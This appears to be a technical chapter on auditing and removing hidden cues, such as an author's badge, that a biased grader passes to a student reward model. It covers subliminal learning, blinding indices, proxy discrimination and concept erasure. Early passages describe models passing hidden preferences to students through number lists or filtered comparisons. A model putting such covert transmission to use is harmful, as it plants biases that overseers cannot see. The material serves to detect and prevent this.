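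Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues argue that it depends on LoRA, a training method that saves computation by keeping the original weights fixed and learning a small add-on to them. The add-on's *rank* limits how complex it can be. In their experiments, mostly with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the top of the conversation. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same opening instruction used in training, and in 12.9% when tested without one. The untrained model named them 8.9% of the time.

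Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the effect can survive training of all the weights, and that the teacher and student don't have to share a starting point. They used small models, with 160 million to about one billion parameters, whose training histories they could compare. The table shows the results for students trained on a biased teacher's numbers. A run counts as a clear success if the student was more likely than every comparison student to name the teacher's animal. The comparison students had learned from an unbiased teacher.

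| Teacher and student | Runs with clear success | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
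| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Success was more common than expected by chance in every row. But the gains were many times larger between identical models, so Cloud and colleagues' condition still describes where the effect is strong. Tang and colleagues' successful run with full training used a model more than 40 times smaller than Nief and colleagues' Qwen model, so both results may be right for the models tested.

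Tang and colleagues also found that part of the signal lay in how often the biased teacher began its lists with each number. They built new lists by drawing numbers at random in those proportions, with no other connection to the teacher. These lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo models. Part of the signal could therefore be detected, but only by comparing thousands of lists with those of an unbiased model.

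This route matters most for withholding cues when the grader and student are closely related models. Developers who hide a cue from the student but train the student on text written by another copy of the same model could still pass on that model's leanings. A small grader from the same family seems less dangerous, because transfer between different sizes of Pythia was weak. Cloud and colleagues' explanation doesn't apply to a human grader, who shares no weights with the student.

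*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can pass between models with different base models when the prompts cover a wide range of subjects. It also describes a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that is closer to grading. Their biased teacher model only scored existing comparisons between answers, and the researchers trained students on the comparisons that agreed with it best. Tang and colleagues cite Aden-Ali's study as evidence that preferences can pass between model families through filtered text. Developers who let a biased model choose which human comparisons to keep could therefore pass on its bias, even if people wrote every answer and gave every label.

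## Testing whether a hidden cue leaks and whether the student uses it

Language models can recover many hidden facts from a text, but whether the forum's student will learn the grader's bias toward badges depends on the particular grader, answers and student. To find out, the developers can identify the cues that change the grader's marks, then test whether the student's inputs reveal those cues and whether the trained student's scores depend on them. For this they need a small set of *trusted labels*, made with enough care or evidence to be treated as correct. On a programming forum, they might get these labels by running the code.

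### Step 1: find the cues that move the grader

The developers first list everything the grader could see and the student can't. The badge and the author's name are obvious, but the page may also have shown the answer's vote count, the comments below it and the author's photograph. If the student gets an edited version of the text, known grader biases, such as a preference for a confident tone, are also worth checking.

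For each answer in the trusted sample, the grader's error is the mark minus the trusted label. The developers regress these errors on each cue in the list. For a yes-or-no cue like the badge, this means comparing the average error with and without it. They should analyze right and wrong answers separately, because a grader can err only by being too harsh on a right answer or too lenient on a wrong one.

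In the forum example, the grader passes 55% of badge-holders' wrong answers and 5% of other people's. With 100 wrong answers in each group, this 50-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is easy to detect. Weaker cues need more data. If a cue raised the pass rate from 20% to 25%, the developers would need about 560 answers in each group for the difference to reach two standard errors. If they test 20 harmless cues at the usual 5% level, they should expect one false alarm on average.

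The regression can also attribute an effect to the wrong cue, which is omitted-variable bias again, now in the audit. If badge-holders get more votes and the grader is reacting to the votes, the regression will show an effect for the badge unless it also includes votes. The developers can avoid this by having graders mark the same answer with and without the badge and comparing the marks. Agan and Starr varied the names on job applications in this way, and Panickssery and colleagues swapped the source labels on summaries. Different people should mark the two versions of an answer, since a grader may recognise one they have already marked.

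A badge is easy to edit because it sits outside the text, but even this edit can change more than the developers intend. If a famous member's name appears without the usual badge, the grader may read the answer more suspiciously. Any change in the grade would then reflect that suspicion rather than the badge's usual effect.

Trusted labels can share the grader's bias, for example if the reviewers who make them also see the badges. Suppose the grader passes 55 of 100 wrong answers by badge-holders, and the reviewers mistakenly label 40 of those 55 as right. That leaves 60 answers labeled wrong, of which the grader passed 15, or 25%. If the reviewers judged everyone else's answers correctly, the badge effect among wrong answers appears to be 20 points instead of 50. The edit test compares the grader only with itself, so it needs no trusted labels and would still find an effect of about 50 points.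 A large disagreement between the two results suggests a problem with the trusted labels. Hiding the badges from the reviewers helps, though they can still guess at an author's status from the prose.

Neither method can find a cue that nobody recorded. For example, a grader may remember an author from last year, or may have heard that a certain answer was good. As a partial check, the developers can ignore the list of recorded cues and train a model to predict, from the text alone, which wrong answers the grader will pass. If the model succeeds, the grader's errors are predictable, whatever the reason, and the student can learn them. This check doesn't reveal which cue is responsible, and it needs many more trusted labels than a comparison of averages.

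### Step 2: test whether the inputs reveal the cue

Next, the developers train a second model to predict the badge from exactly what the student will see. This predictor should be at least as strong as the student, ideally the same model or a larger one from the same family. The forum records a badge status for every answer, so the predictor can learn from the whole archive. The developers therefore need trusted labels only to test it.

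The developers should test the predictor on right and wrong answers separately. Take the harmless case from earlier, in which badge-holders write 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones but have no distinctive style. If half of all answers are right, badge-holders write 60% of all answers. A predictor that could detect only whether an answer is right would guess "badge" for every right answer and "no badge" for every wrong one. It would be correct 70% of the time, compared with 60% for always guessing "badge". Hiding the badge still works here, despite the higher score. Among right answers alone, the same predictor guesses "badge" every time, so it can't distinguish badge-holders' answers from the others. In each test, the developers can use equal numbers of answers with and without badges, so that a predictor with no information scores 50%.

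If a predictor does well in both groups, the cue leaks, but poor performance is only weak evidence that it doesn't. The student may be stronger than the predictor or learn from more data. In a similar case, simple models predicted race from nursing notes far better than physicians did.

The student also sees the grader's marks, which the predictor may not. In the forum example, if badge-holders write half of the wrong answers, they write 55 of every 60 wrong answers that pass. So when the student can tell that an answer is wrong but is told to pass it, it has strong evidence that the answer's author has a badge. Over thousands of answers, the marks work like a noisy copy of the deleted column, and the student can learn from them which style goes with a badge.

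Privacy researchers have studied how much this kind of side information helps an attacker. In *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (2022), Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues describe an attacker who tries to recover a sensitive attribute, such as race, for everyone in a model's training data. The attacker starts with a guess for each person and knows that the developers trained the model to treat the groups nearly equally. An optimization program then changes as few guesses as possible, preferring the least confident ones, until they are consistent with that fact. This improved the guesses on three datasets, and it still worked well when the attacker had to estimate how fair the model was. An attacker without the fairness information would have underestimated how much could be recovered from the data.

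Without assumptions, no test can certify that the cue is independent of the student's inputs given the truth. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves an especially strong version of this for cases where the truth is continuous, like a quality score that can take any value from 0 to 100. In these cases, a test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever the data look like, also detects real dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

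This theorem doesn't apply to the forum because its answers are either right or wrong. Shah and Peters note that when the variable has only two values, the problem becomes two ordinary independence tests, here one among right answers and one among wrong ones. In each test, the developers can control false alarms by shuffling the badges many times and checking how well the predictor does on the shuffled versions. But even an ordinary independence test can reliably detect only some kinds of dependence. If the developers grade answers on a fine scale instead, the theorem applies, and they have to assume something about how style and badges vary with quality.

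### A worked audit

Suppose the developers collect 1,000 wrong answers, half of them by badge-holders, and the predictor guesses the badge correctly for 880. The standard error is

√(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.01

or about 1 percentage point, so the 95% interval runs from 86% to 90%.

If the student infers badges as well as the predictor does, the formula gives the bonus it will learn to award for sounding expert:

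0.5 × (2 × 0.88 − 1) = 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38

Being right adds 0.40 to an answer's score, so on the best estimate a right answer that sounds plain still outranks a wrong one that sounds expert, by 0.02. At the upper end of the interval, the predictor is right 90% of the time, the bonus for sounding expert is 0.40, and the two answers tie. The audit therefore can't rule out that the student will rank them the wrong way round. The Wilson method, another standard way to calculate the interval, puts the upper end at 89.9%, just short of a tie, but that difference of 0.1 percentage points is too small to justify releasing a reward model. Testing four times as many answers would lower the upper end to 89%, where the bonus is still 0.39.

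The interval also leaves out the uncertainty in the badge effect from step 1, the 0.5 in the calculation. If that effect was estimated from 100 wrong answers in each group, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.61. With the predictor at 88%, the bonus for sounding expert would then lie between 0.30 and 0.46. In this audit, better data on the grader would help more than a larger test of the predictor.

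An average accuracy can hide answers that are much easier to identify. Suppose the predictor is right 98% of the time on the most recognisable 60% of answers and 73% of the time on the rest, which averages to 88%. For the recognisable answers, the bonus is 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48. This is more than being right is worth, so the student would rank some of them wrongly even if every estimate in the audit were exact. Developers should check accuracy separately for the predictor's high-confidence and low-confidence guesses.

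They also have to repeat the audit on right answers, because the harmful comparison is between a right answer and a wrong one. In this example, the ranking reverses when the predictor's accuracies on wrong and right answers add up to more than 180%. If its accuracy on wrong answers is 88%, the ranking reverses at 93% accuracy on right answers but not at 91%.

### How clinical trials check their blinding

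Medical researchers have long had to ask whether hidden information stays hidden. In a blinded trial, patients don't know whether they received the real treatment or a placebo, so their hopes should affect both groups equally. Blinding can fail when the treatment has a recognisable taste or side effect. To check, researchers ask patients to guess which group they are in, and summarise the guesses with a *blinding index*. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare the three in use:

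| Index | How it works | Perfect blinding |
|---|---|---|
| James (1996) | Measures disagreement between guesses and true groups, with the most weight on "don't know" | 1 |
| Bang (2004) | Share of right guesses minus share of wrong guesses, within one group | 0 |
| Simple (2024) | Share guessing "treated" in the treated group minus the share guessing "treated" in the placebo group | 0 |

When "don't know" isn't an allowed answer, the Bang index is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of correct guesses. In the audit, *p* is 0.88, which gives the factor of 0.76. If the predictor is equally accurate for badge-holders and everyone else, the Simple index is also 0.76 (0.88 − 0.12).

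The indices can disagree badly. Suppose that in each group of 100 patients, 50 guess correctly and 50 say they don't know. Everyone who guessed was right, so the Simple index is 1, its worst value, but the James index is 0.5, which counts as random guessing. An audit of a student should force the predictor to guess, because the student won't abstain from using a weak hint.

For detecting leaks, the Simple index is the most useful of the three. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* describes an acupuncture trial in which 33 patients given real acupuncture guessed that it was real and 11 guessed that it was a sham. In the sham group, 36 guessed real and 9 guessed sham. Most patients in both groups believed they had received real acupuncture, so their guesses carried almost no information about which group they were in. This blinding counts as a failure on the Bang index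 but a success on the Simple index. Similarly, a badge predictor that always answers "badge" is right about every badge-holder but can't distinguish them from anyone else.

Trialists also use rough cut-offs for the Bang index, such as 0.2 or 0.3, below which they call the blinding successful. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues prefer estimates with confidence intervals to cut-offs. In the forum, the ranking reverses only when the index reaches 0.8, but it would reverse at a much lower value if the grader cared less about correctness, so a general cut-off would be of little use for grading.

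A trial published in July 2026 had the problem that splitting by truth is meant to solve. In *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026) asked 278 women to guess whether they had received a sham or a real procedure, which scratches the lining of the womb and is meant to help women conceive. The results section reports that 161 guessed correctly, 58 guessed wrongly and 59 didn't know, though the percentages in the abstract don't match these counts. The real procedure hurt more, with an average pain score of 4.5 out of 10 against 1.4 for the sham, and women who correctly guessed that they had received it usually gave pain as the reason.

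But some guesses followed the outcome. Among women who guessed at the end of the trial, all nine who had become pregnant after the real procedure guessed that they had received it. Five of the eight who had become pregnant after the sham also guessed that they had received the real procedure, compared with 15 of the 62 sham patients who hadn't become pregnant. The trials found no evidence that the procedure affects pregnancy, so the women were inferring their treatment from results it apparently hadn't caused.

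Patients who improve tend to guess that they were treated, just as a right answer suggests that its author has a badge. *Expectancy Effects Cannot Be Neglected in MDMA-Assisted Therapy Research* cites a recommendation to find out whether unblinding was *benign* (patients guessed from the treatment's benefits) or *malicious* (they guessed from its side effects). Inferring a badge from an answer's correctness is the benign kind, and inferring it from style is the malicious kind. Testing right and wrong answers separately distinguishes the two.

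Partly because of this ambiguity, few trials report a test of whether blinding worked. *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain* describes a review of 1,599 blinded trials in which only 31 did. The *CONSORT 2010 Statement*, a widely used guideline for reporting trials, dropped its request for such a test. Schulz, Altman and Moher (2010) explain that there was little evidence for the practice and some theoretical doubt that any such test is valid. The problem is easier to handle in grading, because developers with trusted labels can hold correctness fixed. Trialists can rarely do the same with a patient's recovery, since the treatment may have caused it.

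Some researchers try to estimate how a leak affects the result. In *The difference between 'placebo group' and 'placebo control'*, Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues (2023) introduced the Correct Guess Rate Curve, which uses data from an imperfectly blinded trial to estimate what a perfectly blinded one would have found. Their simulations show that weak blinding can produce false positive results if patients also expect the treatment to work, so both conditions are needed, as with the badge.

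Unlike the audit, the trials test the people whose beliefs could distort the result. In one trial, cardiologists tried to guess whether a first interpretation had come from an AI system or a sonographer. They said they didn't know 43% of the time, and when they did guess, they were right 57% of the time. That is reassuring if cardiologists are the ones who need to stay blind. But developers need to keep a student model blind, and a person's failure to spot the badge is almost no evidence that the model can't spot it.

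### Step 3: test whether the student relies on the cue

Lensen and colleagues also found that the women often guessed their group, but they couldn't detect that this changed the women's behavior. Couples in both groups timed intercourse similarly and broke the trial's rules about equally often. The behavior was self-reported and the survey was small, so it could have missed an effect. Still, a cue that can be recovered but isn't relied on would produce this pattern, and a predictor can't distinguish such a cue from one that does damage.

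*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) reports that legal and technical writers separate "proxy capacity" from "proxy use". Here, proxy capacity corresponds to whether a cue can be recovered, and proxy use to whether a model relies on it. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, illustrate the difference with a bank that decides whom to lend to by zip code. In one version, the bank picks the zip codes where mostly white people live. In another, it picks one mostly white area and one mostly Black area because both are suburban. Zip codes reveal race equally well in both versions, but the bank uses them as a proxy for race only in the first.

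Datta and colleagues add a version in which the bank favors white areas but hides it by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in one and would probably refuse. They describe this as a case with no link between race and loan offers, even though the bank still infers race and acts on it. Checking average outcomes would therefore not reveal the discrimination.

Their own method looks for an intermediate calculation in the model that both predicts race and changes the output. Race must also predict the result of the calculation. They point out that without this condition nearly every model would fail the test, because enough input features can be expected to predict any protected attribute. The method needs a model whose steps people can read, such as a decision tree. Nobody can read a language model that way, so the developers have to test their student from the outside.

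Researchers can first change the proxies while keeping correctness fixed. They rewrite expert-sounding wrong answers in a plain style and plain wrong answers in an expert style, then measure how much the student's score changes. The score of a student that had learned the full bonus at 88% accuracy would change by 0.38. If the score changes by 0.12, the student relies on style about a third as much as that.

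These edits may accidentally fix the mistake or remove a warning that made the answer useful. For example, removing "in version 3.9" makes the prose plainer but may make a true statement false. The developers can leave the code untouched, rewrite only the sentences around it, and then get new trusted labels for the rewritten versions. They should also rewrite both versions in each pair, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, so that the student isn't reacting to signs of rewriting.

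Even if editing an answer doesn't change the student's score for it, the student may be using proxies that the edit leaves in place. To detect this, the developers can compare the student's average score for badge-holders' wrong answers with its average for everyone else's. At 88% accuracy, a student that fits the labels perfectly shows a gap of 0.29, whatever proxies it uses. But part of this gap could be legitimate, because badge-holders' wrong answers may be closer to right.

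### Checking the grader's known mistakes

The trusted sample includes items that the grader got wrong, which distinguish a student that has learned the task from one that has learned to match the grader. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, used the same idea to test a different kind of detector, linear probes. They trained 96 language models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it named Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They then trained the probes on the models' activations in Alice's prompts and applied them in Bob's, scoring them only on items where the correct answer and Bob's answer differ to see which of the two each probe followed.

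The probes mostly followed the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75% when the researchers trained it on easy questions and tested it on hard ones. So a model can repeat a systematic mistake in its answers while its activations still contain the right answer. Even if the forum's developers find the truth inside the student with a probe, the badge may still affect the student's scores. Some probes with random weights also did fairly well, so a probe for the badge should at least beat random ones. The prompt also included the name "Bob", whereas a student has to infer the badge.

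The developers should compare scores on these items as well as verdicts. At 88% accuracy, the student gives a score of 0.49 to wrong answers that sound expert. If it passes only answers above 0.5, it fails all of them, so its verdicts repeat none of the grader's mistakes even though an answer's style moves its score nearly as much as its correctness does. A slightly larger student could score these answers above 0.5 and pass them.

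The items must also be ones the student didn't train on, or it may have memorised the grader's marks. Even on new items, the student can share some of the grader's mistakes without using the hidden cue, because a hard question can mislead both.

### A control student

To separate innocent agreement from learned bias, the developers can train a second student on marks that contain just as many mistakes but no pattern:

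1. They take a set of training answers with trusted labels and divide it into right and wrong answers.
2. Within each group, they shuffle the grader's marks, so that the same number of wrong answers pass but it no longer matters who wrote them.
3. They train one copy of the student on the original marks and another on the shuffled marks, with identical settings.

The table shows what the two copies would learn in the forum example with enough data, if style reveals the badge 88% of the time.

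| Kind of answer | Student trained on the original marks | Control trained on the shuffled marks |
|---|---|---|
| Right, sounds expert | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Right, sounds plain | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Wrong, sounds expert | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Wrong, sounds plain | 0.11 | 0.30 |

The control keeps a gap of 0.40 between every right answer and every wrong one, but in the student the gap between the two middle rows has shrunk to 0.02. Mistakes that both copies make probably come from the difficulty of the questions or the students' earlier training, and the difference between the copies comes from patterns in the grader's mistakes.

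However, shuffling removes every pattern in the marks, including any that involve length or topic. If the grader also overrates long answers, the control loses that bias too, and the developers may attribute the combined effect to the badge alone. They can keep those patterns in both copies by shuffling marks only between answers of similar length on the same topic.

Biased trusted labels do more damage here, because they make the student look better than it is. If reviewers who saw the badges labeled some badge-holders' wrong answers "right", the shuffle gives those answers the higher marks of the "right" group. The control then also learns to favor expert-sounding wrong answers, and the difference between the copies shrinks. Small trusted sets cause a similar error, because a student trained on a few hundred answers may not learn to use a leak that it would find in a hundred thousand.

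Two training runs also differ by chance, as Lohaus and colleagues found when they retrained a network from a new random start. The developers should therefore train several copies of each kind and compare the averages.

If the student relies on the badge even though the predictor couldn't guess it, the predictor was too weak or was missing something, and the developers should trust the student's behavior. If the predictor can guess the badge but the student ignores it, the result applies only to that student. The next version may train longer, on more of the grader's marks, or start from a stronger model, and it could learn to use the leak. The developers then have to run the reliance tests again or remove the leak.

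## Removing proxies from the student's inputs

If an audit shows that the badge leaks, developers can try to remove the proxies that reveal it. They can edit the text before the student reads it or edit the student's internal representation of it. They don't have to remove every trace of the badge.

If an edit lowers *r*, the accuracy with which the student can infer the badge, from 0.95 to 0.8, the bonus for sounding expert falls from 0.45 to 0.30. This is less than the 0.40 for being right, so the student again ranks every right answer above every wrong one. But 60% of the badge effect remains, since the grader's bonus for a badge is 0.50. A stronger student that raises *r* back above 0.9 would again rank some wrong answers above right ones.

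### Editing the text

In the crudest edit, the developers delete the named fields, such as the author's name, the badge, and perhaps the join date and the signature under the answer. This takes almost no work and removes every direct statement of the author's status. It leaves the prose unchanged, so *r* is still 0.95 in the example.

Redaction also deletes words in the answer that hint at who wrote it, such as an employer's name or the phrase "as a moderator here". The remaining words can still reveal personal information, as Staab and colleagues found with Reddit comments and Adam and colleagues with nursing notes.

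Redaction can create a new proxy. If badge-holders mention employers and past projects more often, the filter deletes more from their answers, and the student can use the number of gaps to guess who has a badge. On a programming forum, the filter can also delete details the student needs, such as version numbers.

Neutral rewriting is more thorough. A language model rewrites every answer in one style, with the same tone, length and layout, which also removes habits of vocabulary and punctuation that nobody thought to list. What the writer chose to say remains, and Lermen and colleagues' agent could identify most of the Hacker News users in its test from that alone, though it had far more material than a single forum answer.

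Rewriting has its own costs. Like the edits in the reliance test, it can change whether an answer is right, and then the grader's mark no longer fits the text. If the student becomes worse at recognizing right answers, the rewriting can defeat its purpose. Write *q* for the accuracy with which the student recognizes a right answer. Looking right then adds

0.4 × (2*q* − 1)

to an answer's score, if half the answers are right and the student's mistakes about correctness are unrelated to its mistakes about the badge. At *r* = 0.8, the bonus for writing like a badge-holder is 0.30, so looking right outweighs it only if *q* is above 0.875. A rewrite that lowers *r* from 0.95 to 0.8 but also lowers *q* from 1 to 0.85 still leaves some wrong answers above right ones. Developers therefore need to repeat both the leak test and the check against trusted labels on the rewritten text.

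### Training against a badge predictor

Developers can also leave the text unchanged and alter the student's *representation*, the list of numbers it computes from each answer. In *adversarial training*, they train a second network, the adversary, to predict the badge from the representation. Each training step adjusts the adversary to improve its predictions and adjusts the student to make them worse. This method acts on the representation itself, unlike the penalty on unequal outcomes that Lohaus and colleagues tested, which often made networks better at recognizing a protected attribute.

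Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested it on tweets in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. In one experiment, a network learned to predict whether a tweet had originally contained positive or negative emojis. The attribute to hide was the author's race, which the dataset's creators had estimated from location and wording. Half of the tweets came from each racial group, so guessing the author's race would be right 50% of the time.

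Without an adversary, a separate predictor could infer race from the network's representation 64.5% of the time, although race was unrelated to the task. With an adversary, the removal looked complete during training, because the adversary's accuracy dropped to 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then kept the trained network fixed and trained a new predictor with the same design on the same data. Its accuracy was 56.0%, and 59.7% on 166,000 tweets that the network hadn't seen. For three other combinations of task and attribute, new predictors reached 57.3% to 63.1%.

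During training, the adversary has to adapt to a representation that changes at every step, whereas a fresh predictor trains on a fixed one. Elazar and Goldberg also suggest that training may not have adjusted the representation of rare words often enough. The tweets that almost every fresh predictor classified correctly contained rarer words than the others.

Using larger adversaries, stronger penalties or several adversaries at once did not remove the leak completely, and no setting worked best on every dataset. Five adversaries lowered the fresh predictor's accuracy to 54.8%, while accuracy on the main task fell from 67.4% to 63.8%. With ten adversaries, the network couldn't learn the task at all.

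A leak this small might not matter for ranking answers. At *r* = 0.597, the forum's student would add only about 0.10 for writing like a badge-holder, compared with 0.40 for being right. But Elazar and Goldberg used small networks, and their predictors were no larger than the adversaries they were checking, so a modern language model might recover more from the same representation. The leak was also larger when race and sentiment were correlated in the training data, as badges and correctness may be on a forum. In that case, the fresh predictor was right 60.6% of the time with one adversary and 58.6% with five.

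### Linear erasure

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee that a proxy is removed, so researchers have looked for edits with provable guarantees. The best known is least-squares concept erasure (*LEACE*, 2023), which changes a representation so that no linear predictor, such as a linear probe, can use it to detect a chosen attribute.

The guarantee holds because badge-holders' answers and other people's answers have the same average representation if and only if no linear predictor of the badge can do better than a constant guess on any *convex* loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy.

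If the two groups' representations have the same average, no linear predictor can do better than the best constant guess. Replacing each answer's representation with its group's average cannot raise the predictor's expected loss, because the loss is convex. If the averages are equal, the predictor then gives every answer the same output, so its original loss was at least as high as that of a constant guess.

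LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the representation as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance. For a representation *x* with overall average *m*, the edited version is

*x*′ = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *m*)

*W* rescales the representation so that it varies equally in every direction. *P* picks out the part that is correlated with the badge, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a yes-or-no cue, the edit removes a single direction. The developers need to know the badges in the data they use to calculate *W*, *P* and *m*, but they can then apply it to answers whose authors they know nothing about.

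The guarantee holds exactly only on the data used to calculate the edit, and it applies to convex losses, not to accuracy. For example, suppose half of the badge-holders write 50 words, the other half write 350, and everyone else writes 200. The average lengths are equal, so a linear predictor trained with cross-entropy learns nothing from length. But the rule "more than 300 words" identifies half of the badge-holders with no false positives.

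A nonlinear student can do much more damage. Suppose badge-holders sound confident when they are wrong and hesitant when they are right, and everyone else does the reverse. If half of each group's answers are right, tone has no correlation with the badge, and neither does correctness. LEACE would therefore change nothing. A linear student would indeed ignore tone, but a student that can combine tone with correctness can work out exactly who has a badge:

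| Answer | Author | Score the student learns |
|---|---|---|
| Right, hesitant | badge-holder | 0.95 |
| Wrong, confident | badge-holder | 0.55 |
| Right, confident | no badge | 0.45 |
| Wrong, hesitant | no badge | 0.05 |

Among confident answers, this student ranks the wrong ones above the right ones.

*LEACE* tested the method on short biographies that BERT, an early language model, had turned into representations. After the edit, a linear classifier could guess each person's gender no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The edit also reduced the typical gap between how often the profession classifier recognized men and women in the same profession, from 0.198 to 0.084.

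However, when the researchers refitted the profession classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158 and accuracy to 78.1%. The refitted figure is more relevant to withholding, because a student trains on the edited inputs and can adapt to them. After refitting, erasure had removed only about a fifth of the gap, even though the classifier was linear. The edit doesn't change the biographies' profession labels, which were still associated with gender.

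A language model also processes text through many layers, and a later layer can recompute what an edit removed from an earlier one. *LEACE* therefore proposed *concept scrubbing*, which applies the edit to each layer in turn. Removing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction loss of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of randomly chosen directions left it at 0.69. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which was worse than predicting words from their frequency alone.

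Removing a badge should hurt performance far less than removing parts of speech, which matter to almost every sentence. The researchers wanted tests on narrower concepts. They also didn't know whether a model trained with the edit in place would learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly. Training would favor this in the forum's student, because inferring the badge lowers its loss.

### When a proxy also signals correctness

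Removing a proxy hurts the student's accuracy more if the proxy is also evidence of a good answer. In the earlier case, 60% of expert-sounding answers are right, 40% of plain ones are right, and the student has no other way to judge. If it always prefers the expert-sounding answer, it will be correct in about 69% of comparisons between a right and a wrong answer that differ in style. Without style, it has to guess, and it is correct in half of them. The student's preference for style is much too strong, but it helps here. It does harm once the student has better evidence, because style can then outweigh that evidence.

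Erasing the badge causes a related problem if badge-holders are right more often. Suppose they are right 70% of the time and everyone else 40%, so a score that gives one point for a right answer averages 0.7 and 0.4. After LEACE, every linear score must have the same average in both groups. If a right answer still earns one point in each group, the score has to subtract 0.3 from every answer by a badge-holder.

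He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. If an attribute is associated with the correct label, and a representation has the same average for each of the attribute's groups, then no linear score on that representation can both distinguish correct labels and treat the groups alike once the label is known. Making the attribute undetectable across the whole dataset therefore conflicts with the condition that protects the student's ranking, which is that the text must reveal nothing about the badge once you know whether the answer is right.

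They tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat one. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The tube is like a badge that good answers tend to have, and earlier research had found that image classifiers use it as a shortcut.

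He and colleagues also built a variant, task-conditional LEACE, that equalizes the averages separately for images with and without a collapsed lung. In the forum example, the developers would erase the badge separately among right and wrong answers. In the table, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last two rows show how well a predictor could detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

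| AUC | Original | After LEACE | After task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube given the diagnosis, linear predictor | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube given the diagnosis, best predictor tried | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made the linear model much worse at its task, especially on lungs that doctors had already treated. Treated cases were easier to recognize than untreated ones before the edit and harder afterwards. The forum equivalent would be a student that has trouble recognizing right answers written by badge-holders. The task-conditional version avoided most of this loss in performance and hid the tube about as well. Neither version stopped a neural network from finding the tube.

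He and colleagues had to test within each diagnosis to find that the images still revealed whether a tube was present. The usual audit would have missed this. A linear predictor of the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to calculate the edit, as LEACE guarantees. The researchers' best predictor without the diagnosis reached 0.804, less than the 0.886 possible from the diagnosis alone.

The gain was smaller on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, such as smiling and high cheekbones, where the task-conditional version helped mainly when the two attributes were strongly associated. Its average advantage on the linear task wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The researchers also used images and took representations from models they kept fixed, so the experiments don't show how a language model would adapt in training.

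Task-conditional erasure would also be difficult for forum developers because it requires them to know which answers are right, and they have only a small set of trusted labels. In each round of the X-ray tests, the researchers had only about 100 images with a tube and no collapsed lung to calculate the edit from, while each representation contained 768 numbers. They think this is why a linear predictor could still detect the tube in that group after the edit. The forum's most important group, wrong answers by badge-holders, could be just as small.

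Developers have plenty of the grader's marks, but using them in place of the truth would remove the wrong information. In the original forum example, badge-holders are right as often as everyone else, but the grader is easier on them. As a result, 90% of the passed answers by people without badges are right, compared with 63% of those by badge-holders. Among passed answers, the lack of a badge is therefore a sign of correctness, and erasing the badge would erase part of the signal that the student should learn.

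### Nonlinear erasure

After LEACE was applied to representations of the celebrity photographs, a linear predictor reached an AUC of only 0.538 to 0.554 on new data, depending on the model that produced the representations, but a small neural network reached 0.863 to 0.903. Language-model students are also nonlinear, so linear erasure doesn't prevent the nonlinear inference they are most likely to use.

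Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain why several earlier nonlinear erasers failed. Those methods map the representation into a richer space of features and erase the attribute linearly there. This stops predictors that are linear in the richer space, but other predictors can still recover the attribute. In a test on biographies, existing nonlinear methods left men and women distinguishable within each profession.

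Their own method, Obliviator, trains a series of networks to reduce a measure of statistical dependence that includes nonlinear patterns. It also tries to preserve task information, and it works gradually so that the researchers can see how much task accuracy they lose at each level of erasure. They report that it guards against nonlinear predictors and loses less accuracy than other methods. The loss was smaller still with representations from more capable language models, which separate different kinds of information more cleanly. If this holds for graders' cues, a stronger student could be better at inferring the badge but also lose less accuracy when the badge is erased.

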